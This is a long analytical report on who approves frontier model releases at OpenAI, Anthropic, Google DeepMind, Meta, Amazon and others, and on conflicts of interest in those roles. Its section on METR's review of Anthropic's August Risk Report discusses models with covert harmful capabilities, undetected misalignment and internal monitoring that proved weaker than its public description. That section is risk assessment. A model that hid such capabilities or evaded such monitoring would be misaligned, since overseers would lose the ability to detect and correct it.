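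The SSC falls short as an outside check. Its members served on the same board as Altman and, as directors, shared responsibility for the company's success. They also relied on OpenAI's leaders for briefings, and relied on them more after the staff members were removed, because Weng and Pachocki had known things about the models that a retired general or a lawyer would have to ask about. Kolter was the only academic AI researcher left. The campaign group Not For Private Gain noted in 2026 that all the members were part-time and that there was no public evidence they had dedicated staff.

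Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors who had resigned after Altman's return, doubted that any board could do the job alone. They wrote in the Economist in May 2024 that self-regulation of this kind would "end up unenforceable" without external oversight, "even with the best of intentions". They wrote from experience, having served on a formally independent board that dismissed Altman and saw him reinstated within days. The SSC's power to delay a model was more modest than the power to fire Altman, and perhaps easier to use, because a delay was less likely to set employees and investors against the board.

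For some time, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had used this power. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer, saying its proceedings were confidential, and described the power as an ability to "request delays".

Kolter gave more detail under oath when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information had held up a model before the final review. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony is the best evidence that the September change had a practical effect, but he chairs the committee, and requests that management accepted do not show what would happen if it refused one. The dates of the two formal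 requests are not public, so either may have come well after 2024.

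## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer from October 2024 to 2026

On 15 October 2024, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Chief Science Officer, replaced Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The same day, Anthropic gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a role in the final decision on whether a model was safe enough, which he would make with the RSO. OpenAI had removed its own chief executive from its safety committee a month earlier.

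### The handover

Anthropic announced the change in one paragraph near the end of a long post about version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company gave no reason for choosing Kaplan and did not say which research teams reported to him as Chief Science Officer.

Kaplan took on a bigger job than McCandlish had started with, because version 2 replaced several fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic had just broken some of those rules. One round of tests in the first year was late, and version 2 lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic also disclosed on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish a required sixfold margin in effective compute between a model that passed and one that would be dangerous. Version 2 dropped the sixfold figure. It also ended the board's advance approval of tests, on the ground that the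 best tests changed too often.

Anthropic's reasons for the changes are believable. Its staff had been rushing to test every three months, and a rushed test is more likely to miss what a model can do. Nobody knew how to calculate a sixfold margin with confidence. But each change left the two people who now approved the results to decide something that had previously been set by a rule.

The announcement also created the post of Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the teams that had to comply with the policy. Anthropic listed five groups that contributed, including the Frontier Red Team, which assesses dangerous capabilities, and the team that drafts the policy. It is unconfirmed who took the job. The policy gives the Head no part in approving models, so this is not a safety decision role, but it probably makes it feasible for the RSO to also serve as chief scientist. A chief scientist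 would struggle to check on five teams in person, and would depend on the Head to learn whether they were complying.

### Kaplan's tenure and stake

Kaplan's start date is clear, but whether Kaplan still holds the role in late 2026 is unconfirmed. The current policy describes the officer without naming anyone, so Anthropic could appoint someone else without revising it. It is therefore safer to attribute decisions made in 2026 to the Responsible Scaling Officer than to Kaplan.

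Kaplan's position as a founder is better documented. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes a special share for a company owned by the seven co-founders. Kaplan and McCandlish are both among its owners. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of a minority of the directors.

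The special share has no economic value, but as a co-founder, Kaplan probably also has a large stake in the company through ordinary shares. If so, deciding to hold back a model could cost him a lot of money.

### Six duties and two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, makes the RSO responsible for implementing the policy and lists six duties:

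1. proposing changes to the policy when needed;
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments;
3. checking major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy;
4. overseeing implementation, including whether the work has enough resources;
5. receiving and dealing with reports that the company has broken the policy;
6. making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

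The sixth duty matters a great deal because Version 3.4 relies on phrases such as "significantly more capable" and "major role", and somebody has to decide when they apply.

The main approval is for the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. After the chief executive and the RSO approve it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) receive the report along with the internal criticism, which lets directors see whether staff had doubts that the two officers overrode.

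The report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for continuing relies heavily on other developers' risks. Suppose a report concludes that systems like Anthropic's pose a high risk across the industry, but that a pause would achieve little because two rivals have similar models. The report must then compare those rivals' models and safeguards with Anthropic's, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

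If the same report had found the risk to be low, the signatures of the chief executive and the RSO would have been enough. This gives them an incentive to understate the risk, because they lose control of the decision if they admit it is high. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks even when its own contribution to them is small, but the same two people apply that promise.

### When the complaint is about the officer

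Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed staff to report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The RSO would be badly placed to receive complaints about their own conduct, and the company promised a way to take those to one or more directors.

Anthropic widened these reporting channels in February 2026 and published the new rules in March. Staff can now report to another executive instead of the RSO or, if the complaint is about the RSO, to a director. They can also ask informally whether something might be a violation before reporting it formally. The company promises to investigate promptly and protect the person who made the report.

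The board also receives more information than it used to. Under version 2.2, the RSO updated directors on substantial cases and overall trends, and could decide which cases were substantial. Under version 3.4, the company sends directors quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, whether or not it has substantiated them. It must also promptly notify the board of any substantiated breach that poses a material safety risk. Prompt notice was one of the RSO's seven duties under version 2.2, and is the only one no longer on the list.

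The RSP does not say which director should receive a complaint about the officer. Dario Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. Both founded Anthropic with Kaplan. An employee with a grievance against a co-founder would presumably prefer to take it to a director chosen by the trust, and Anthropic could easily guarantee that option.

### Which checks grew and which shrank

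Version 2.2 was the last policy before the rewrite of February 2026, so it is the natural comparison with version 3.4.

| Check | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the board and the trust | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after the chief executive and RSO approve the Risk Report |
| Failure to show that a model is below a threshold | Anthropic treats the model as over the line and must apply stronger safeguards | The chief executive and RSO weigh the risks and benefits in the Risk Report |
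| What the RSO can do alone | Order a full assessment; limit further training of a borderline model | Declare that the public Risk Report is significantly redacted |
| A case based on rivals' risks | The board can lower the required safeguards after consulting the trust | The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report |
| Outside review of the substance | Anthropic seeks expert input | Compulsory for significantly redacted reports on "highly capable" models, or at the trust's request |
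| Staff access to the full findings | A subset of staff, with minimal redactions | At least 200 employees, with none |

Except for the rule on rivals' risks, the checks that shrank applied before a decision, while most of those that grew apply afterwards. Outside reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and trust consider the report, but has not committed to doing so.

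The RSO has lost two powers that, under version 2.2, did not require the chief executive's agreement. The officer could order a full assessment of a model that did not meet the usual trigger for one. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer could also cap its further training until stronger protections were ready. Both powers belonged to a system of regular tests and fixed safety levels that no longer exists, so Anthropic may not have set out to weaken the officer. Still, an RSO who is worried about a borderline model now has to withhold approval from a shared decision.

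More employees now see the findings than under version 2.2, which gave most staff only summaries. Under version 3.4, at least 200 people see everything, and all staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic had promised regular-clearance staff the whole report in the first releases of version 3, and it attributed this slight reduction to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Having 200 colleagues who see everything is a real restraint on an officer tempted to sign a weak report, particularly as the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

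### What the trust can and cannot do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more influence over safety than it did in 2024, though much of it is indirect. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. In principle, the trustees could replace a board that let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve anything they wanted.

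Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the trust a more direct role. The trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report or parts of one, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs its approval. Anthropic must also brief it regularly on training, test results and safeguards. Like the RSO, the chief executive and the board, the trust can declare a public report significantly redacted.

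The trust cannot stop an ordinary approval. The chief executive and the RSO make the decision and then inform the trust. The board must consult the trust on changes to the policy but does not need its consent. The trust's only veto covers cases that rely on other developers' risks, and the chief executive and the RSO have a large say in whether a report is written that way.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". He reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He may underrate the April powers, which are specifically about safety. But he is right that the trust's strength depends on the founders' tolerance, and Anthropic has so far given the RSO's job to founders.

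### One person, two jobs

Both of Anthropic's publicly named Responsible Scaling Officers have held a senior technical post at the same time. The best argument for combining the roles is that the evidence the officer must weigh is technical and hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, studied internal Anthropic data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. An officer with a background in law or compliance would have to rely on somebody else to interpret such material. At Anthropic that person might well be the Chief Science Officer, who would then influence the officer's decisions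 without being responsible for them.

Rank matters too, particularly when the RSO reviews large commercial contracts. A middle manager who objected to a partnership worth billions would probably lose the argument. A co-founder also has a kind of independence that a hired officer would lack, with little to fear from one bad quarter or an irritated chief executive.

But the RSO also has to judge whether Anthropic's research is going dangerously fast. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve their successors, the core of the business plan, and as warning that the company would lose to its rivals without it. The policy treats a dramatic acceleration of AI progress through automated research as a danger threshold. A Chief Science Officer would want to report that acceleration as a success, but the same person, as RSO, has to decide whether it has gone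 far enough to require stricter rules.

A critic raised a version of this objection as soon as Kaplan was appointed. In the discussion beneath *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the critic wrote that the trigger for safeguards now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan" instead of on tests specified in advance. Another reader replied that the first policy had not fully specified its tests either. This reader also argued that the chief executive and the RSO could only approve or reject a case the responsible team had already made, so the change added a veto but did not let them declare a dangerous model safe. The critic accepted both points and withdrew part of the comment, but still thought the link between test results and required responses had become much weaker.

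The reply was a good defence of version 2, which required stronger safeguards if the case for a model failed, whatever the two officers thought of the benefits. It is a weaker defence of version 3. The officers now decide whether the whole argument is adequate, including the claim that the benefits justify the risks, and the policy sets few fixed consequences if part of the argument fails. The staff who draft the argument also work for the officers.

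Anthropic has responded to the general worry by involving people other than the officer. The chief executive must also approve, the board receives the internal criticism, and a third party checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures. The third party's review is explicitly about procedure, so it could confirm that the officer had signed a report without assessing whether the officer should have signed it. None of these measures restricts the officer's other work.

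The arrangement would be easier to defend if Anthropic split the duties. Interpreting the policy and receiving complaints require less technical expertise than approving a model, and someone without a research post could do both. The Chief Science Officer could still sign the Risk Reports, but someone else would interpret the rules that govern them.

### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains the argument that the two approving officers accepted as adequate. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe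 was low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tested that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as models improve. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

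After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This finding is more worrying for the RSO's office than the disagreement over argument, because the public version gave outsiders too favourable a picture.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The policy sets a stricter standard for a full outside review, which lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. METR expected different terms in future, and by November Anthropic could redact only non-public information, while METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

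The policy required Dario Amodei and the RSO to approve the August report. Anthropic judged the risk to be low, so the ordinary procedure presumably applied, without a vote by the board or the trust. It is unconfirmed whether Kaplan was the RSO who approved it.

### The threshold for automated research

The second case concerns the threshold most relevant to a Chief Science Officer's work. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the second condition, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate, and automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause. In the policy's example, if models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate means two years of gains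 in one, or an 81-fold increase.

Earlier versions also had a lower threshold, which version 2.2 set at the ability to automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later version 3 replaced the old thresholds. The change removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were close to reaching, but the company now assesses misalignment risk in its regular reports whether or not a model can do a junior researcher's job.

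The company then revised the new threshold twice, in April and on 8 July. The July revision made clear that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would be without them. Anthropic argued that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, which is a reasonable argument for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The timing of this change was unfortunate, because it took effect a week before 15 July, the date at which the August report assessed the company's models.

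In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference. Well-specified tasks are only part of the "aggregate capabilities" in the policy, so the estimate does not establish whether the models had crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot determine this either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

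Five days later, in an amendment to its S-1, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts. The announcement does not identify who made the decision. Under the policy, the RSO makes judgement calls on how to apply it, and the RSO and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. It is unconfirmed who signed this decision or whether the board or the trust voted on it.

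The distinction between future and current models could affect whether the next Risk Report, due by February 2027, needs full outside review. The policy requires that review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company has crossed it only because of models it expects to build, the RSO could decide that none of its current models qualifies.

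## Google DeepMind's safety councils, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind, the Google unit that builds the Gemini models, has not published a role equivalent to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and its safety framework has never given one person the job of signing off on a model. For seven and a half months in 2025, the framework named three councils that could approve the company's response to a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind has disclosed who led two of them. Later versions of the framework mention only an "appropriate governance function".

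### The two councils and their leaders

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) reviews the unit's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's general rules for AI work. The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from future, more powerful systems. Both names appear on Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety*, which was online in March 2026. It is unconfirmed whether either council has changed its name since then.

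The page names Shane Legg as leader of the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as co-chairs of the RSC. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2 April 2025) names the same three people. Their start dates are unconfirmed, and the other members of both councils are not public.

Legg, Ibrahim and King each hold another post. Legg is a co-founder of the company and its Chief AGI Scientist, which makes him the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, though it is unconfirmed whether Legg works directly on building Gemini. Ibrahim is chief operating officer, a job that gives anyone in it reasons to want launches on time. King, whose main job is closest to the council's work, was Senior Director of Responsibility in April 2025 and later became a vice president. Pairing an operations chief with a responsibility chief is sensible, but the operations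 chief presumably outranks the responsibility chief.

The role of Anca Dragan, who has led safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, in safety decisions is less clear. Dragan was the first-named author of the April 2025 post and a co-author of *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the framework's third version. The April post does not name Dragan as a council member, though Dragan could be one of the unnamed members. No version of the framework assigns a formal decision to the head of safety and alignment. Whether Dragan also had model-development duties is unconfirmed.

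Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) identified Tom Lue as Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, a title that sounded more like a policy officer's. The framework Google published that day gave neither post a role.

### What each version of the framework lets them decide

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when it could lead to severe harm without safeguards, for example by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. The company sets earlier warning thresholds to give itself time to prepare.

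Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024), if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take extra steps such as running more precise tests. No council or officer had the job of choosing between those options. The company was only "exploring internal policies" on when to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies".

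Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, dated 4 February 2025, introduced the councils. Under this version, if a Gemini model reached the warning threshold for cyberattacks, staff would assess how close it was to the critical level and write a response plan, which might include a halt to deployment or development. The plan would then need approval from governance bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. If the model went on to reach the critical level, a governance body would also have to accept its safety case, a written argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough, before general release.

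Approving a plan that can include a halt is a substantial power, but the wording doesn't specify whether one council's approval was enough, who chose the council, or whether some other body could act instead. Two months later, Dragan and colleagues, including Legg, described the AGI Safety Council as "making recommendations on safety measures". Perhaps it approved response plans and gave advice on everything else. Still, it is unclear whether a refusal by Legg's council would have been binding.

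On 22 September, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed the council names and the section on governance. It also changed when approval was required. The "appropriate governance function" had to accept the safety case before a model at a critical level went to outside users. If the danger was that the model could speed up AI research, approval was also required before large-scale internal use. Version 3 no longer stated who approved the response plan, and it dropped the explicit option of putting a model on hold. Under version 2, the AGI Safety Council had periodically checked how the company was carrying out the framework. Version 3 replaced this with an assessment at least once a year, which unnamed "corporate governance bodies" would review.

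In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) restored a governance section. The three-sentence section states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but does not say what they are.

The unnamed function has plenty of discretion under version 3.1. Before an external release, it must find the remaining risk acceptable, and it can take into account that a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected. It can let a small group of trusted testers use a model without the usual capability assessment. It must also approve high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, when a model has reached one of the thresholds for that danger. The framework does not give it a say over further training. Google DeepMind acknowledges that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis",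 so there is good reason to want to know who makes them.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, welcomes the update overall but criticises the governance section for omitting who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. It also notes that the new version refers to "Google" where earlier ones had "Google DeepMind". Some decisions might have moved up to the parent company, or a lawyer might only have changed the wording. Version 3.1 was still the latest that Google DeepMind listed in July 2026, but we have not confirmed whether a newer one has appeared since.

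### Who approves a release

Google's annual reports on AI responsibility come closer to showing who makes the final decision on launches. In Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), unnamed "executive reviewers" assess test results, safeguards and risks before making a launch decision. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases".

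On that description, the forum makes the final decision in an ordinary case. Google has not made its chair, members or voting rule public. The forum may be the framework's "appropriate governance function", but Google doesn't say so. It is also unconfirmed whether the AGI Safety Council or Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule the forum. The 2026 report's account of Gemini 3 doesn't clarify this, because Google writes only that "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy".

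The same report describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Google does not present it as a successor to Legg's council, though the two are easy to confuse. Like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it includes directors, but Google does not say it can delay a model.

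| Body | Published part in model decisions | Named leaders | Leaders' other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Council | Could approve response plans, February to September 2025; makes recommendations | Shane Legg, by April 2025 | Co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Could approve response plans, February to September 2025; reviews projects against the AI Principles | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, by April 2025 | Chief operating officer (Ibrahim); senior director, later vice president, for responsibility (King) |
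| Google Trust & Compliance Council | Could approve response plans, February to September 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Launch Review forum | Approves model releases, as of February 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| AGI Futures Council | Advises the board and management | Unconfirmed | Members are senior Google managers and Alphabet directors |

### Several reviewers or one officer

A council is harder to pressure than a single officer. A chief executive who wants to release a delayed model would have to persuade or replace a whole council instead of one person, which is harder and more likely to be noticed. A council can also combine kinds of expertise that one person rarely has. The three bodies in version 2 covered extreme risks, ethical principles and, judging by its name, legal compliance. The third belonged to Google rather than Google DeepMind, so its members may have been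 more independent of the people who built the model.

How much protection a council gives depends on its voting rule. Suppose three reviewers each independently have a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in a safety case. If all three must approve, the flaw gets through 0.8% of the time. If two approvals are enough, it gets through about 10% of the time. If one is enough and the company can ask each reviewer in turn, it gets through about 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a single officer.

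The "and/or" in version 2 is compatible with all three rules. There is no evidence that Google has ever gone from council to council looking for approval. But the councils would presumably read the same safety case from the same staff, so the reviewers' mistakes would be related, and three reviewers would catch less than the first calculation suggests.

The argument for a named officer is that it makes clear who is to blame for a bad decision. If Anthropic approves a model that it should have held back, its policy identifies the two people who approved it. A council member can reasonably assume that somebody else checked the biology results, and afterwards nobody outside can tell who objected. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a comparison of companies' policies, shows the difference. Its entry on Anthropic's governance begins with a job title, while its entry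 on Google DeepMind's quotes the sentence listing councils that might be involved.

Anthropic was slow to name its first officer publicly, which weakens the accountability advantage of an officer over a council, since an anonymous officer is not much more accountable to the public than an anonymous council. A council with published members and recorded votes could offer most of an officer's accountability and be harder to pressure. Google DeepMind has published neither members nor votes, so outsiders can see the main drawback of a council but have to take its advantages on trust. On the public evidence, Anthropic's design is easier to hold to account, even though its officer is more exposed to pressure.

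### The reorganisation of August 2026

A council should also survive staff changes better than a single post does, and Google DeepMind had many staff changes in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that on 5 August Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chair of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini models, reporting to Pichai. The next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had already missed its June launch target.

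No version of the framework gave the chief executive a formal part in approving models, so the change did not alter the official safety process. But Kavukcuoglu, who ran the unit day to day, was now also directly responsible for a product that was behind schedule. This matters if the council leaders report to him, which is unconfirmed. Hassabis kept a role in AGI strategy, but it is unconfirmed whether that role includes a seat on any of the councils.

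Later that month, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* by Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers. The group reported fears that the move would compromise the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats.

The concern about access is the most convincing. Reviewers who no longer work alongside the people training a model will probably hear about problems later, and may have to ask for test results they used to see routinely. Independence could increase or decrease. The team would no longer answer to the managers who build Gemini, but global affairs has its own interest in how Google looks to governments and the public.

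King's title suggests a close connection with this team. If King moved with it, one of the RSC's two co-chairs would now work outside the unit whose projects the council reviews. It is unconfirmed whether King moved, or whether King, Ibrahim and Legg still led their councils in December 2026.

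## Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI published safety frameworks in 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes them among the twelve it compares. Most of these documents assign safety decisions to a rank or function, such as "senior leadership", and none names the person responsible.

An outsider has to match the wording of each framework with news about who runs what. Meta's framework uses a title that a known executive holds. At Amazon, the match depends on an organisation chart, and at Microsoft and xAI there is too little information to make a match.

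| Company | Latest known framework | Who approves a release, in the company's words | Holder | Does the approver run the unit that builds the models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" | Alexandr Wang, reported as Chief AI Officer; the director is unconfirmed | Yes, in Wang's case |
| Amazon | 2025 | "Amazon's senior leadership" | Probably includes Peter DeSantis (an inference) | DeSantis does; the other members are unconfirmed |
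| Microsoft | February 2026 | "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| xAI | June 2026 | Nobody specified | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Meta's Chief AI Officer

Version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* described a "centralized review process" that involved "senior decision-makers" throughout development and release. Their identities are unconfirmed, and the phrase could cover anyone from a research director to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

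Meta changed who ran its AI work a few months after it first published the framework. Many people considered Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, a flop, and Fortune (2025) described a controversy over whether Meta had rushed the release and inflated the model's test scores. In June Meta invested more than $14 billion in the data company Scale AI. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to head a new team working on artificial general intelligence, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. Meta called the new organisation Meta Superintelligence Labs. AI CERTs, a certification company, gives Wang's title as Chief AI Officer, though the date he took it is unconfirmed.

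The title of Chief AI Officer became important for safety decisions on 8 April 2026, when Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and a safety report on a model called Muse Spark. The framework still mentions senior decision-makers, but it also gives specific duties to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

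Staff at Meta usually test a model before adding safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the director then assign it a risk threshold, which determines the protections Meta must have in place before it can consider deployment. Once the safeguards are ready, staff assess the remaining risk, and the Chief AI Officer "or" the director decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model.

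A later section of the same framework differs slightly. In it, the director carries out the whole process of risk assessment and deployment under the Chief AI Officer's supervision, but needs the Chief AI Officer's approval to deploy a model.

Neither reading of Meta's approval rule lets the director veto a model he or she considers too dangerous to release if the Chief AI Officer disagrees. If either official can approve a release, the Chief AI Officer can do it alone. If only the Chief AI Officer's approval counts, the director, as a subordinate, can only advise against it. The director has more influence earlier on, because both officials have to assign the risk threshold, but Meta does not explain what happens if they can't agree on one.

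Wang can therefore approve models that Wang's own organisation builds. This is the clearest overlap between development and approval at any of these four companies. It goes further than the overlap between Jared Kaplan's two posts at Anthropic, because the chief executive must also sign off there. MediaPost wrote that Wang "drives AI decisions at Meta" and described new models developed under Wang's leadership. It also cited a March 2026 New York Times report that one of them, code-named Avocado, had missed its planned release that month, so Wang was also responsible for a late product.

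It is unconfirmed whether Wang personally approved Muse Spark, but Meta promises that its safety reports will describe the internal process behind each recommendation to deploy a model.

Meta has other checks, some probably outside Wang's organisation. Before any new launch across the company, a risk review must confirm that the safeguards are in place. An internal governance function periodically examines how Meta manages risk, and the board oversees product and regulatory compliance. The launch review could be a serious obstacle to an unsafe model, but the framework does not specify who runs it or whether the Chief AI Officer can overrule it.

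The arrangements for complaints are weaker. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. But every report ultimately goes to the Chief AI Officer and the director, as well as to the governance function, so Wang would receive any complaint that he had approved a model improperly. Anthropic lets staff take complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member instead, and Meta could adopt that rule without changing anything else.

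The new framework still makes it easier to hold someone accountable than the old one did. The old one referred to "senior decision-makers", which could have meant a dozen people, while the new one names the Chief AI Officer. That officer must also ensure that the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough staff, money and computing power, and so would share responsibility if the safety team lacked them. It is unconfirmed who the director is, what other posts the director holds, or whether Wang was still Chief AI Officer in December 2026.

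### Amazon's senior vice president

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* requires the testing team to notify senior leadership if tests show that a model has passed one of the company's danger thresholds. The report goes to the senior vice president who runs the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and reviews the tests of those safeguards as part of deciding whether to release the model.

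Whoever leads model development at that rank is on the list because of that job. Replacing that person would not remove the conflict of interest, because Amazon's description of the role creates it.

How much this matters depends on who else decides, which Amazon's framework does not specify. If the "senior leadership" that makes the decision is the same three people who receive the report, the security chief and the lawyer could outnumber the senior vice president who builds the models. If it is the chief executive and a wider group of executives, the senior vice president could be just one of many decision-makers, or the one the others defer to on technical questions.

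For most of 2025 the senior vice president was very probably Rohit Prasad. Nusca (2025) reported in *Amazon shakes up its AI leadership* that Prasad had led Amazon's AGI team since 2023 and overseen its Nova models, after serving as head scientist for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. GeekWire identified Prasad as a senior vice president. The framework does not mention Prasad, so the identification is inferred from the organisation chart, but Prasad closely fits the framework's description of the role.

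On 17 December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. Peter DeSantis, who had spent 27 years at the company, would take over, leading a new organisation and reporting directly to Jassy. DeSantis had overseen the teams that designed the infrastructure of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025). The announcement, quoted in CRN's *Amazon CEO Says New AI Leader Has ‘Unified Focus’*, put DeSantis in charge of Amazon's largest AI models, its custom chips and its quantum computing work.

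According to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026), DeSantis still led the AGI unit as a senior vice president a year later. Any warning about an Amazon model since Prasad left has therefore probably gone to DeSantis. Both ran the unit that built the models, but DeSantis is responsible for more products.

An executive with three lines of business depends less on any one model, which could make an unwelcome safety finding easier to accept. But Amazon now designs its models and chips together, so a delay to one can hurt the other, and this could make such a finding harder to accept. Amazon launched Ergo, a model for software engineering and office tasks, on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026) and presented it at its annual cloud conference in Las Vegas. Mzekandaba reported that the company had designed Ergo together with a new chip system, Trainium3SR. Holding the model back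 for more safety tests would have left a gap in the conference programme and removed a showcase for the chip.

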